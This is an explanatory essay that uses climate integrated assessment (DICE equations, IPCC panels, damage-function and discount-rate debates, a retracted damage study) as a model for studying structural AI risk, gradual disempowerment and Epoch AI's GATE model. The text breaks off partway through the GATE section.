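# Integrated climate assessment as a model for studying structural AI risk

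## What climate assessment joins and what structural AI risk is

Integrated assessment combines results from several sciences to answer a question that none of them can answer alone. Climate researchers have developed it since the 1970s, because economic activity warms the air and the oceans, and that warming in turn damages the economy. Structural AI risk is a newer idea, and refers to harm that arises from the way artificial intelligence changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, rather than from a single accident or misuse. Studying it also requires tracing causes across several disciplines, so climate research is an obvious place to look for methods.

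### One tonne of carbon dioxide

A power station burns coal because households and factories want electricity and coal is a cheap way to supply it. How much it burns depends on incomes, prices and the available alternatives, which economists and energy engineers study. Chemists, oceanographers and ecologists work out how much of the emitted carbon dioxide the seas and forests absorb and how much stays in the air. Climate physicists calculate the warming from that concentration. Agronomists, doctors and biologists study how the warming affects crops, human health and species, and economists try to put a money value on part of the harm. A government may then tax emissions, cap them or do nothing, and political scientists and lawyers study that choice. William Nordhaus's *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* (2017) sets out the same sequence, from economic activity through emissions,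 concentrations and climate to harm and policy. The sequence is a loop, since policy changes the economic activity at the start.

In a March 2026 paper in *Nature*, Marshall Burke of Stanford University and his colleagues estimated the damage done by single tonnes of emissions. According to Nature Asia, they used a set of climate models to turn emissions into warming, and a statistical estimate of how temperature affects economic output to turn warming into losses. They estimate, according to a summary in the database Climate Attribution, that a tonne emitted in 1990 had done $180 of damage worldwide by 2020 (range $40 to $530) and will do another $1,840 by 2100 (range $500 to $5,700). On the central figures, less than a tenth of that damage had happened in the first thirty years. Other researchers isolate one kind of harm. *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (Nordqvist,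 2026) reports a study that traced $41 of lost output to each extra tonne in 2025, counting only the output lost because heat makes people less productive.

The social cost of carbon is the cost of emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A physicist can calculate the tiny extra warming but can't price it. An economist can estimate how a hot year affects output but needs someone else to supply the temperature. Neither can simply add a correction for the other's subject at the end, as hurricanes show. Physics indicates that a warmer ocean is likely to make hurricanes stronger, and Nordhaus estimated from American data that their damage rises with the ninth power of wind speed. If both are right, winds that are 10 per cent faster do about 2.4 times the damage, so a small error in the predicted wind speed causes a large error in the estimated damage.

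Specialists may also disagree about questions where their fields overlap. In a 1994 survey, Nordhaus asked economists, atmospheric scientists and ecologists what extreme warming of 6°C by 2090 would cost the economy. According to Schneider and Lane (2005), in *Integrated Assessment Modeling of Global Climate Change*, the natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times higher than those of the conventional economists, a gap that anyone who wants a single answer has to address.

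### Models and panels

Schneider and Lane distinguish multidisciplinary work, in which each field contributes its own results and nobody combines them, from interdisciplinary work, in which the combination explains something the separate results could not. Climate researchers have two main ways of doing interdisciplinary work.

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that links parts of several sciences. By the definition Schneider and Lane take from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a full-scale IAM has four parts: the human activities that produce greenhouse gases, the carbon cycle, the response of the climate, and the response of ecosystems and the economy. The output of each part is the input of the next. IAMs vary greatly in size. Nordhaus's DICE has twelve behavioural equations and can simulate a thousand years in five seconds, while the largest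 models may have half a million variables.

The other is the assessment panel, a body of experts who read the published research and write down what it supports. The IPCC is the leading example. It does no modelling of its own for its assessments. Its authors work in three groups, on the physical science of climate (Working Group I), impacts and adaptation (II), and mitigation, meaning ways to cut emissions (III). They join the research in their own thinking and in the text they agree on.

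The difference matters most when experts disagree or a subject is hard to measure. A modeller who faces the 20-to-30-fold gap has to choose a number or run the model several times with different ones, whereas a panel can describe both positions and explain why they differ. A panel can also discuss losses that have no price. Stanford University's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026) notes that Burke and his colleagues left the loss of biodiversity and of cultural homelands out of their estimates because GDP does not capture them. However, the economic growth assumed in one chapter of a report may not match the emissions in another, while a modeller has to reconcile the two to run an IAM. Shared scenarios, which are common descriptions of how the world might develop, partly solve this problem by letting separate groups start from the same future without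 sharing a model.

Models and panels developed over the same two decades. In 1974 Nordhaus, who had been building models of energy use, went for a year to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, where he shared an office with a climatologist, Allan Murphy. In a 2019 interview with IIASA, he recalled that when Murphy asked whether he knew about climate change, he replied, "Well, a little bit, not much." He spent the year adding emissions and the carbon cycle to his energy model. Some readers thought the resulting paper weird or even funny. But according to IIASA's *From Ice Age to Heat Wave*, hardly anyone had examined what a changing climate would mean for people, or what they could do about it. In 1978 the White House asked the US National Academy of Sciences for advice on the carbon dioxide problem. In the 1980s modellers applied the same approach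 to acid rain in Europe.

The IPCC came out of diplomacy as much as science. In 1985 scientists at a conference in Villach, Austria, called for researchers and policymakers to examine policies together. Three international organisations then set up a six-member advisory group, but its limits soon became obvious, according to the International Science Council. In 1988 the United Nations Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization founded the IPCC. According to the IPCC's history, its first task covered the science, the social and economic impact, and possible responses. IPCC's *Timeline* (2023) shows that the first report, in 1990, had three volumes along those lines. The IPCC needed projections of future emissions, and early IAMs supplied them. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, treats the rise of the modelling field and the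 development of IPCC scenarios as inseparable. *Anticipating futures through models* (van Beek, Hajer and colleagues, 2020) traces much of the modellers' later prominence to their readiness to adjust their scenarios to what policymakers wanted to know.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019, most analysts sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Misuse happens when somebody uses a system unethically, such as to make a fake video for political disruption. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, meaning the person or machine that directly caused it. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means examining how a technology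 changes the situation in which people make decisions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railways of 1914. Armies relied on railways with interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped cause and widen the First World War, even though the trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates the idea but proves nothing about AI.

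They also suggest a way to recognise a structural cause, which is to imagine that one person had behaved differently. In a clear case of misuse or accident, a better-motivated criminal or a more careful engineer would remove much of the danger. Where the cause is structural, the danger would stay about the same whoever changed their conduct. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

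AI can change the pressures people face, and existing pressures shape what people do with AI. If AI helped one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its deterrent and strike early in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had blamed its vision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

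The Uber crash was plainly an accident too, which points to a difficulty with the concept of structural risk. Kyle Kilian, a researcher at the Transformative Futures Institute, defines structural risk broadly, to include incentives, imbalances of power and chains of events that feed back on themselves. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) accepts that most AI risks then have structural underpinnings, and he cites researchers who think that most are structural by nature. A category that covers nearly every AI risk does little to distinguish one from another. This is less of a problem for Zwetsloot and Dafoe's proposal, because they meant the structural view to complement the accident and misuse views. The narrower sense of structural AI risk, harm that would remain if nobody misused a system and no system malfunctioned, does identify a separate subject.

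Climate change fits that sense well. Nobody burns coal in order to warm the planet, and one household that stops burning it barely reduces the warming. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list climate change, along with segregation and war, among the bad outcomes that can arise without anyone wanting them, and for this reason they wanted social scientists and historians to join the study of AI.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

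Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the displacement of workers only briefly, as one example of a structural effect. Six years later Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) built a much larger argument on it in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They ask why the economy, culture and the state serve human wishes tolerably well. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the systems need people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to pay for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so firms have to offer what workers will spend their wages on.

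The same holds outside the economy. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, and even a dictator needs human guards. Ideas need people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruins its believers tends to die out with them. If AI systems do the work, staff the police and pass on the ideas, these limits weaken, even if no AI seeks power and every AI system does what its owner asks. Competition encourages this change, since a firm or a state that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not.

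Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the three systems can work against people as easily as for them. Voters could tax the owners of AI and share out the proceeds, but companies can use their money to shape policy and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. Protecting people in one system can also weaken their position in another. If people live on state payments instead of wages, the state gains a hold over them just when it no longer needs their taxes. Losses of influence could add up in this way until people cannot reverse them, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

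The best historical evidence Kulveit and colleagues give concerns rentier states, whose governments rely on income from oil or similar sources and so depend less on their citizens. Political scientists have linked this to weaker political participation. It is uncertain how well the analogy would hold for an old democracy whose revenue moved from wages to AI profits. Earlier fears that machines would replace workers also came to little in the long run, because people moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may compete with people across nearly all mental work. The main question is whether enough work will remain that people do better than AI, and for how long. Kulveit and colleagues offer few measurements of their own and call for more, including a measure of AI's share of GDP separate from the shares of labour and capital.

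### The same kind of chain for AI

One strand of this argument, the one that runs through taxes, can stand beside the tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Carbon dioxide | Who studies it | AI | Who studies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power station burns coal | Economists, engineers | An AI system learns to do a job | Computer scientists |
| The gas builds up in the air | Chemists, oceanographers | Firms replace staff and the wage share of income falls | Labour economists |
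| The planet warms | Climate physicists | Tax revenue shifts from wages to profits | Specialists in public finance |
| Crops fail and work slows | Agronomists, doctors, economists | Governments need citizens less and heed them less | Political scientists |
| Governments tax or cap emissions, or do not | Political scientists, lawyers | Governments regulate AI firms, or the firms shape the rules | Political scientists, lawyers |

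Invented numbers show how the middle links connect. An economy produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to profits. The government takes 30 per cent of wages and 20 per cent of profits, so it collects 26 units, 69 per cent of them from wages. Suppose AI then takes over so much work that the wage share falls to 30 per cent, while output grows to 150. At the same tax rates, the government collects 34.5 units, 39 per cent of them from wages. It has about a third more revenue and depends far less on the people who work. A finance minister might see nothing wrong, but Kulveit and colleagues warn of just this combination, in which prosperity hides a loss of influence.

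A labour economist would have to supply the 30 per cent figure, and the forecast behind it would depend on what computer scientists expect AI to do. The tax specialist's step is then simple arithmetic. Research on rentier states offers a mechanism and a set of cases, but no estimate of how much influence a citizen loses when the wage-funded part of the budget drops from 69 to 39 per cent. Climate researchers face a similar problem, since Nordhaus calls the step from warming to economic damage the most difficult part of an IAM. But they can measure warming in degrees, while political influence has no accepted unit.

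Kulveit and colleagues expect the work to need economics, political science, sociology, anthropology and several other fields. An equation could plausibly link a labour economist's results to a tax specialist's work. It is unclear whether an equation could also link them to a political scientist's work, or whether that would need scenarios that all of them share or a panel whose authors read one another's literature.

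## How a climate-economy model puts a price on emissions

Economists call the smallest IAMs cost-benefit IAMs because they compare the cost of cutting emissions with the monetary value of the damage avoided. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which Nordhaus first developed around 1990. The United States and other governments have used it to estimate the social cost of carbon. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the current version, DICE-2023. It models the world as one economy that makes one good, and time advances in five-year steps.

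The economic half of DICE is a standard theory of growth. A society can consume what it produces, or invest part of it in capital, such as machines and buildings, and consume more later. Nordhaus added a second kind of investment, cutting emissions, which reduces consumption now and raises it later by limiting the damage from warming.

### From output to temperature

The loop starts with production:

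Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is world output in a year before any climate losses, K is the capital stock, L is population, and A is productivity, or how much a given amount of capital and labour can produce. Barrage and Nordhaus take population from United Nations projections and productivity growth from other economists' forecasts, so neither responds to the climate in their model.

Output leads to emissions:

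E = (1 − μ) × (σ × Y + land emissions)

The symbol σ (sigma) is the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of output, and μ (mu) is the control rate, the share of emissions that policy prevents. An earlier draft, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, gives 2020 values of 0.291 tonnes per $1,000 of output for σ and 5.9 billion tonnes for emissions from land use. If the world produces $130 trillion a year and policy prevents 5 per cent of emissions, E is about 42 billion tonnes. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that σ would at first fall by 1.5 per cent a year without new policy. Methane and other gases have a separate equation with the same control rate.

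Some of the carbon dioxide leaves the air again. DICE has four notional reservoirs to represent this, and none of them corresponds to a real place:

change in R = ξ × E − R / (α × τ)

Each reservoir R receives a fixed share ξ (xi) of emissions and loses carbon at a rate that depends on τ (tau), a number of years. The carbon in the air is the 1765 amount plus what the four reservoirs still hold. The factor α (alpha) slows the losses as the land and the oceans fill up. In a comparison of detailed carbon-cycle models, 30 per cent of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70 per cent of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes. Older versions of DICE left this effect out. The new equations follow the historical record closely, although Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that these equations do badly with very large pulses.

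Carbon in the air traps heat. Radiative forcing, the resulting change in the Earth's energy balance, follows a logarithm:

F = 3.93 × log₂(M / 588) + forcing from other gases

M is the carbon in the air in billions of tonnes, 588 is its value in 1765, and log₂ counts doublings. When M reaches 1,176, it has doubled once and carbon dioxide contributes 3.93 watts per square metre. Another 588 billion tonnes adds only 2.3 watts per square metre, because a second doubling would take 1,176 billion tonnes. Each extra tonne therefore traps slightly less heat than the one before. The formula comes from measurements and climate models and is among the best-supported parts of DICE.

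Forcing warms the surface with a delay, mostly because the oceans take up heat slowly. DICE has two temperature terms of the same form:

new T = old T × e^(−5/d) + q × F × (1 − e^(−5/d))

In the fast term, d is 4.07 years and q is 0.44. In the slow term, which represents the deep ocean, d is 236 years and q is 0.324. Total warming is the sum of the two terms. If carbon dioxide in the air suddenly doubled and stayed at that level, the world would be about 1.25°C warmer after five years, 2.2°C after a century and 3.0°C in the end. Barrage and Nordhaus chose the parameters so that this eventual warming, called the climate sensitivity, matches the IPCC's best estimate.

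Economists have made mistakes in this half of the loop. *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling* (Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger, 2024) cites work by Simon Dietz and others that compared the climate equations in economic models with current climate science. Most of the models had warming follow emissions much too slowly and left out the weakening of natural carbon sinks. Both errors made the recommended carbon price too low. But Dietz and his colleagues could find the errors because they had climate science to check the equations against, and Barrage and Nordhaus replaced the faulty part.

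### From temperature back to output

The damage function turns warming into lost output:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

Ω (omega) is the share of output lost and T is the warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius. Warming of 3°C reduces output by 3.1 per cent, and 4.5°C reduces it by 7.0 per cent. The coefficient on the square of warming, 0.003467, is based on three estimates that add up to the loss at 3°C. A survey of published studies gives 1.6 per cent, a study of tipping points (large and partly irreversible changes, such as the loss of an ice sheet) adds 1 per cent, and Barrage and Nordhaus add 0.5 per cent, about a sixth of the total, by their own judgement for whatever the studies miss. The equation assumes that losses rise with the square of warming and in proportion to output, and that the speed of warming makes no difference. The coefficient is almost twice the one in the 2016 version.

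Cutting emissions also uses up output. In 2020 the share was

Λ = 0.109 × μ^2.6

so preventing half of all emissions would have cost 1.8 per cent of output and preventing all of them 10.9 per cent. By 2100 the cost of preventing all of them falls to 2.7 per cent, on the assumption that clean technology gets cheaper. The output left over is

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × Y

and people consume or invest it. What they invest becomes part of the capital for the next five years, and the loop starts again.

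The equations that link emissions to warming are based on measurements, or on climate models that scientists test against measurements. The damage function has no comparable support, and population, productivity and the price of clean energy are projections. The model treats all these numbers alike, regardless of how well supported they are, and combines them into a single dollar figure.

### The price of one more tonne

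To find the social cost of carbon, a modeller adds a little extra carbon dioxide in one year, traces its effects through the model and adds up the lost consumption in all later years. Suppose that the air holds 882 billion tonnes of carbon, the world is already 2°C warmer and output is $200 trillion a year. An extra billion tonnes of carbon dioxide contains 0.27 billion tonnes of carbon, half of which stays in the air. Forcing rises by about 0.0009 watts per square metre, and a century later the world is about 0.0005°C warmer. Under the damage function, this extra warming costs about $1.3 billion a year, or $1.30 a year for each tonne emitted.

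One tonne of emissions does a small amount of harm every year for a very long time, and the total depends on how much a distant loss counts today. Economists use a discount rate to convert future losses into present value. At a yearly rate r, a loss of X dollars in n years is worth X / (1 + r)^n now. A loss of $1.30 a year for ever is worth $26 today at 5 per cent and $130 at 1 per cent. The estimates from DICE vary by much more than this fivefold difference, because damage grows as the world becomes warmer and richer, so more of it falls in the distant future.

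| Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion lost in 100 years | Social cost of carbon in DICE, per tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 billion | $485 |
| 2% | $138 billion | $176 |
| 3% | $52 billion | $87 |
| 4% | $20 billion | $49 |
| 5% | $7.6 billion | $32 |

For their main estimate, Barrage and Nordhaus use a rate that declines over time instead of any of these constant rates. They start from a safe return of 2 per cent a year and add half of a 5 per cent risk premium, because they judge that investments in cutting emissions share about half of the risk of ordinary investments. They admit that the evidence for the one-half is thin. The resulting rate is 4.5 per cent in the near term and declines later because long-run growth is uncertain. With these rates and current policies, the social cost of carbon is $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020, $78 in 2025 and $175 in 2050, all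 in 2019 dollars.

DICE can also search for the best policy, the path of saving and emission cuts that makes welfare as high as possible. Welfare is the sum of everyone's satisfaction from consumption, with less weight on later years. It's worth preventing one more tonne as long as that costs less than the damage the tonne would do. Under the cost equation, preventing the last tonne costs P × μ^1.6, where P is the price at which clean technology could replace all fossil fuels. Barrage and Nordhaus put P at $515 a tonne in 2050, using results from process-based IAMs, the large models that represent energy systems in detail. Preventing 39 per cent of emissions then means a carbon price of about $114, close to the $115 they report for the best policy in 2050.

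On that policy the world warms by 2.6°C by 2100, compared with 3.6°C under current policies, and people are better off by the equivalent of $120 trillion today. Holding warming to 2°C gains $107 trillion, so small changes in the assumptions can change which policy comes out ahead. Barrage and Nordhaus find that the 2°C target passes the cost-benefit test with a discount rate of 2 per cent or with higher damages. All these results assume that every country adopts the same carbon price from 2025, an assumption they call highly optimistic.

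### What supports the damage function

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thinks models of this kind are close to useless for policy. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he describes most damage functions as "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". No economic theory indicates how output should fall as temperature rises. The data cover short periods and small changes in the weather, so they can't show what happens in the decades after 5°C of warming. Modellers therefore choose an equation and set its parameters so that the losses at 2 to 4°C match common opinion. Nordhaus supported his 2008 numbers with an IPCC statement that 4°C of warming could cost 1 to 5 per cent of GDP, but the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of IAMs.

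Pindyck also doubts that warming only lowers the level of output in a given year. If it permanently destroys ecosystems or diverts money from research and new equipment, it slows growth, and the losses accumulate. He cites a study of 136 countries over 50 years in which higher temperatures reduced growth rates. In DICE, a hot year directly reduces that year's output and affects later years only through lower investment.

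The charge was fairer in 2013 than it is now. Barrage and Nordhaus start from a survey of damage studies, so most of their damage estimate for 3°C has some empirical or modelling basis. They also tested an alternative damage function from Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, whose literature review supports a loss of about 9 per cent at 3°C. This raises the social cost of carbon in 2020 from $66 to $124. But published damage estimates differ several-fold, and nobody has observed a world 4°C warmer. Barrage and Nordhaus warn against using their equation beyond 4°C.

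Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, was interested in exactly those higher temperatures. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, started from Nordhaus's 2008 damage function and added one term. The share of consumption that remains after warming of T degrees is

1 / (1 + (T / 20.46)² + (T / 6.081)^6.754)

This is Nordhaus's equation with the last term added. At 3°C the quadratic term is 0.021 and the added term only 0.008, so the two versions nearly agree. At 6°C the quadratic term is 0.086 and the added term is 0.913, which together cut consumption in half.

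| Warming | Nordhaus, 2008 version | DICE-2023 | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 2% lost | 3.1% lost | 3% lost |
| 4°C | 4% lost | 5.5% lost | 9% lost |
| 6°C | 8% lost | 12.5% lost | 50% lost |

In a world economy of $200 trillion, annual damage at 6°C of warming is about $75 trillion higher in Weitzman's version of DICE than in the current one. No observation can show which is right. Weitzman admits that he chose the 50 per cent loss at 6°C himself, and he writes that "all damage functions are made up", especially for extreme situations. He argues that his is more plausible than one in which people keep 56 per cent of their consumption after 18°C of warming, which is far beyond anything humans have experienced.

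A mistake at 6°C matters only if such warming is reasonably likely, and that depends on the climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Physicists calculate it as λ / (1 − f), where λ is that warming without feedbacks and f measures the feedbacks, such as the extra heat that more water vapour traps. If λ is 1.2°C, an f of 0.6 gives 3°C, 0.7 gives 4°C and 0.8 gives 6°C. Each equal increase in f adds more warming than the last, so modest uncertainty about feedbacks leaves a long tail of very high possible sensitivities.

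Weitzman compared three probability distributions for climate sensitivity. All three give a 50 per cent chance that it is above 3°C and a 15 per cent chance that it is above 4.5°C. The probability that it is above 10°C is 1.4 per cent in the distribution with the fattest tail, 0.1 per cent in the middle one and less than one in a million in the thinnest. If greenhouse gases settle at the equivalent of 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 280 before industrialization, the middle distribution and Weitzman's own damage function give a 19 per cent chance of losing more than half of consumption. With the same distribution and Nordhaus's damage function, the chance is about 0.1 per cent.

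Weitzman also assumed that all the damage would occur 150 years in the future and discounted it at 6 per cent, a rate at which a dollar lost then is worth about a hundredth of a cent today. With the quadratic function, the concentration of greenhouse gases made almost no difference to present welfare. With his function, the risk of disaster outweighed even this discounting. He concludes that the main reason to limit emissions is insurance against extreme outcomes.

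There are several objections to this conclusion. Weitzman calls his damage function artificial, and the 12°C of warming at which it gives a 99 per cent loss would probably take millennia. Pindyck argued in 2011 that a fat tail does not by itself justify heavy emissions cuts. Barrage and Nordhaus point out that temperatures in their scenarios stay between 1 and 4 degrees for the first hundred years, the range their equation was designed for. However, DICE uses a single climate sensitivity of 3°C, so it models only a middle path of warming, and Weitzman is worried about the chance of warming well above that path. The tipping-point losses that Barrage and Nordhaus added to the damage function only partly address his concern.

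### Ethics in the discount rate

Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics for the British government, published in 2007, implied a social cost of carbon above $200. A year later, Nordhaus estimated it at around $20. Pindyck attributes the gap to differences in their inputs, including the discount rate, and argues that either man would have come close to the other's estimate with the other's assumptions.

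Economists usually build the discount rate from three numbers:

r = δ + η × g

The discount rate is δ + ηg. Delta (δ) is the rate at which wellbeing counts for less simply because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and eta (η) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, Nordhaus's values of 1.5 per cent for δ and 2 for η give a discount rate of 5.5 per cent, while Stern's values of almost zero for δ and 1 for η give about 2 per cent. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, expresses the two values of δ as yearly factors of 0.985 in Nordhaus's DICE model and 0.999 for Stern. Over a century, the first factor reduces the weight of a person's wellbeing to 22 per cent of its present value, and the second to 90 per cent.

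Stern saw no ethical justification for counting people less because they are born later. The mathematician Frank Ramsey, whose growth theory is the basis of DICE, had called such discounting ethically indefensible. Nordhaus instead chose values that match actual returns on investment. The usual argument for this is that if ordinary investments earn 4 or 5 per cent, spending money on emission cuts that earn 2 per cent leaves future people poorer than they could have been. Barrage and Nordhaus add that their baseline describes the world as it is without defending it, and compare themselves to a marine biologist who makes no moral judgement about what whales eat.

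The comparison holds for a forecast but not for the search for a best policy, because the word "best" depends on the weights given to different generations. Market returns show how people trade their own consumption this year against their own consumption later, but it is much less clear that they show what people think they owe to strangers in 2150. Pindyck concludes that δ is a choice for policymakers and that no model can determine it. Setting δ to zero does not settle the discount rate either. Weitzman combined a δ of zero with an η of 3 and arrived at 6 per cent, because he valued people equally whenever they live but assumed that a dollar matters far less to rich descendants.

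Cai reports a survey of experts in which the median recommended discount rate was 2 per cent. At a constant 2 per cent, DICE gives a social cost of carbon of $176. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) reports $185 from a different model, GIVE, at a near-term rate of 2 per cent. Barrage and Nordhaus conclude that recent models give similar estimates when they use the same discount rate. But the GIVE estimate still has a range of $44 to $413 with the discounting method fixed.

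According to Pindyck, Stern also argued in 2013 that the models' damage functions ignore many possible effects of climate change, some of them catastrophic. Barrage and Nordhaus concede much of this. The studies they survey generally omit species loss, ocean acidification, extreme weather and social unrest. They add 0.5 per cent of output by judgement to cover such omissions, but nobody can check whether this is enough.

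### A retraction, and wider ranges

Economists have tried to replace judgement with data by comparing the weather and economic output of many regions over several decades. One such study, published in *Nature* in 2024 by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), became unusually influential. It covered swings in temperature and rainfall as well as average temperature. It also allowed a climate shock to slow growth for some years but not permanently, a compromise in the debate over whether climate change affects the level of output or its growth rate.

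The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, included the study's damage function in the long-term scenarios its members use to think about climate risk. According to Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*, the November 2024 scenarios put losses at 15 per cent of world GDP by 2050 with 2°C of warming, and 30 per cent by 2100 with 3°C. Those losses were three times the NGFS's earlier estimates, and the loss at 3°C is about ten times that in DICE.

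*Nature* received formal critiques of the paper in August 2025. According to the NGFS (2025), one problem was that the results changed when the critics removed a single country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. Another was that the paper counted neighbouring regions as separate pieces of evidence even though they tend to have similar weather and economic shocks, which made the result look more certain than it was. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the critiques. They revised the data and the method, but *Nature* decided that the changes went beyond a correction, and the three retracted the paper on 3 December 2025.

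PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) maintains that damage up to mid-century is still substantial in the revised analysis and still costs more than cutting emissions. Outside reviewers had not yet checked that analysis when PIK made the statement. The NGFS left its scenarios in use and told users to keep the retraction in mind. Most results that concern only the shift to clean energy are unaffected. The NGFS promised a new method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026.

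EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that a debate about the true damage figure does not remove the threat. That is right, since nobody has shown that the damage is small. But the episode also shows that errors in one country's data can noticeably change an estimate for the whole world, so the method does not yet provide the solid foundation that Pindyck was asking for. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* summarises a report that recommends giving ranges instead of single figures and fitting damage functions separately at 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 degrees. Its example of a range for 3°C is a loss of 44 to 88 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent in DICE. Estimates now differ greatly even at 3°C, where Pindyck in 2013 still saw a rough consensus that damages would be small.

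Other researchers build the uncertainty into the model. Cai describes a version of DICE in which the climate may cross a tipping point at an unknown time, with the crossing more likely as the world warms. Before the crossing, the social cost of carbon is well above that in ordinary DICE, because each tonne avoided helps to prevent or delay the event. After the crossing, the social cost drops sharply because cutting emissions can no longer prevent it. With five tipping points that affect one another, including the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, the initial social cost is nearly eight times as high as it is without tipping points.

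Bauer et al. (2024), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, treat the shape of the damage function as uncertain too, and run their model with several. They find that keeping warming below 2°C is worthwhile at discount rates of 2 per cent or lower, even with pessimistic assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions. This result holds whichever of their damage functions is right, but it still depends on the discount rate and on which damage functions they included.

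### Explicit models and unstated judgement

Pindyck would replace the models with a simpler method, in which economists and climate scientists agree on a plausible range of catastrophes, measured by the percentage of the capital stock lost, and on rough probabilities for each. They could then work out the benefit of avoiding those catastrophes. He compares this to the Cold War, when analysts had no data on the likelihood of a nuclear war but could still judge whether arms control was worth having.

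Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors reply that IAMs have improved a great deal since 2013. Machine learning now makes it possible to solve models with many regions and risks, the data are richer, and the climate equations are closer to climate science. They cite a 2024 paper by John Weyant to support their view that the models are now a valuable tool for decisions. This is a good answer on the climate equations and computing, but it helps less with damage at high temperatures, because a faster solution method provides no evidence about a world that is 5°C warmer.

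A stronger defence is that a government can't avoid putting some value on emissions. Setting fuel standards for cars or approving a coal-fired power station implies some price for a tonne of carbon dioxide, even if nobody has written it down. A model makes the assumptions behind a price visible, so others can dispute them one at a time, which they can't do when an expert simply recommends a tax of $50. Pindyck could explain the gap between Stern and Nordhaus because both had stated their discount rates, and critics of the Potsdam study could remove Uzbekistan and rerun the analysis.

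Pindyck would answer that a figure such as $66 looks more precise than it is, and that people may quote it without its assumptions. That is a danger, though modellers can reduce it by publishing the whole table of estimates, as Barrage and Nordhaus do. Pindyck's own method would use fewer equations but would still need a discount rate and some estimate of damage. He doesn't think ignorance is a reason to wait, and he sets out a case for a carbon tax of $21 or $33 a tonne that governments could adjust as they learn more. Both figures were US government estimates that officials had produced by running DICE and two other IAMs.

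## Integrated models of AI and the economy, and the risks they leave out

In March 2025 the research institute Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and called it an integrated assessment model of AI automation. Like DICE, it models a loop, in which people invest in AI, AI takes over more human work, the economy grows, and part of the growth pays for more AI. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) wanted *GATE* to explain AI engineering to economists and growth theory to AI researchers. Anyone can change the model's inputs on a website and see how the results change.

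### From money to computing power

Developers train an AI system once, on a large body of data, and then run it as often as they like. Both steps use computing power, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single sums that a chip performs. AI systems have improved fairly predictably as developers used more computing to train them. Better algorithms have also reduced the computing needed for a given performance, by half every 8 to 16 months in the studies that Erdil and colleagues cite. GATE combines both influences in a measure called effective compute:

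C = Q × S

Q is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a year. S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025. If better algorithms raise S to 4, the same chips do as much work as four times as many chips did in 2025.

Research raises S, but with diminishing returns:

yearly growth of S = θ × R^0.14 × S^(−0.32)

R is spending on software research, and θ is a constant set so that S initially grows by 70 per cent a year. Doubling R speeds up progress by only 10 per cent, while each doubling of S slows it by about 20 per cent. To keep the same pace after S doubles, developers have to spend almost five times as much. The exponent on R, 0.14, comes partly from the history of the chess program Stockfish, which had the best data.

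In GATE, a dollar initially buys about 10^18 operations a year, and hardware research raises that number in the same way. Better software improves every chip already installed, while hardware advances help only those who buy the new chips. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, praised it for capturing this difference.

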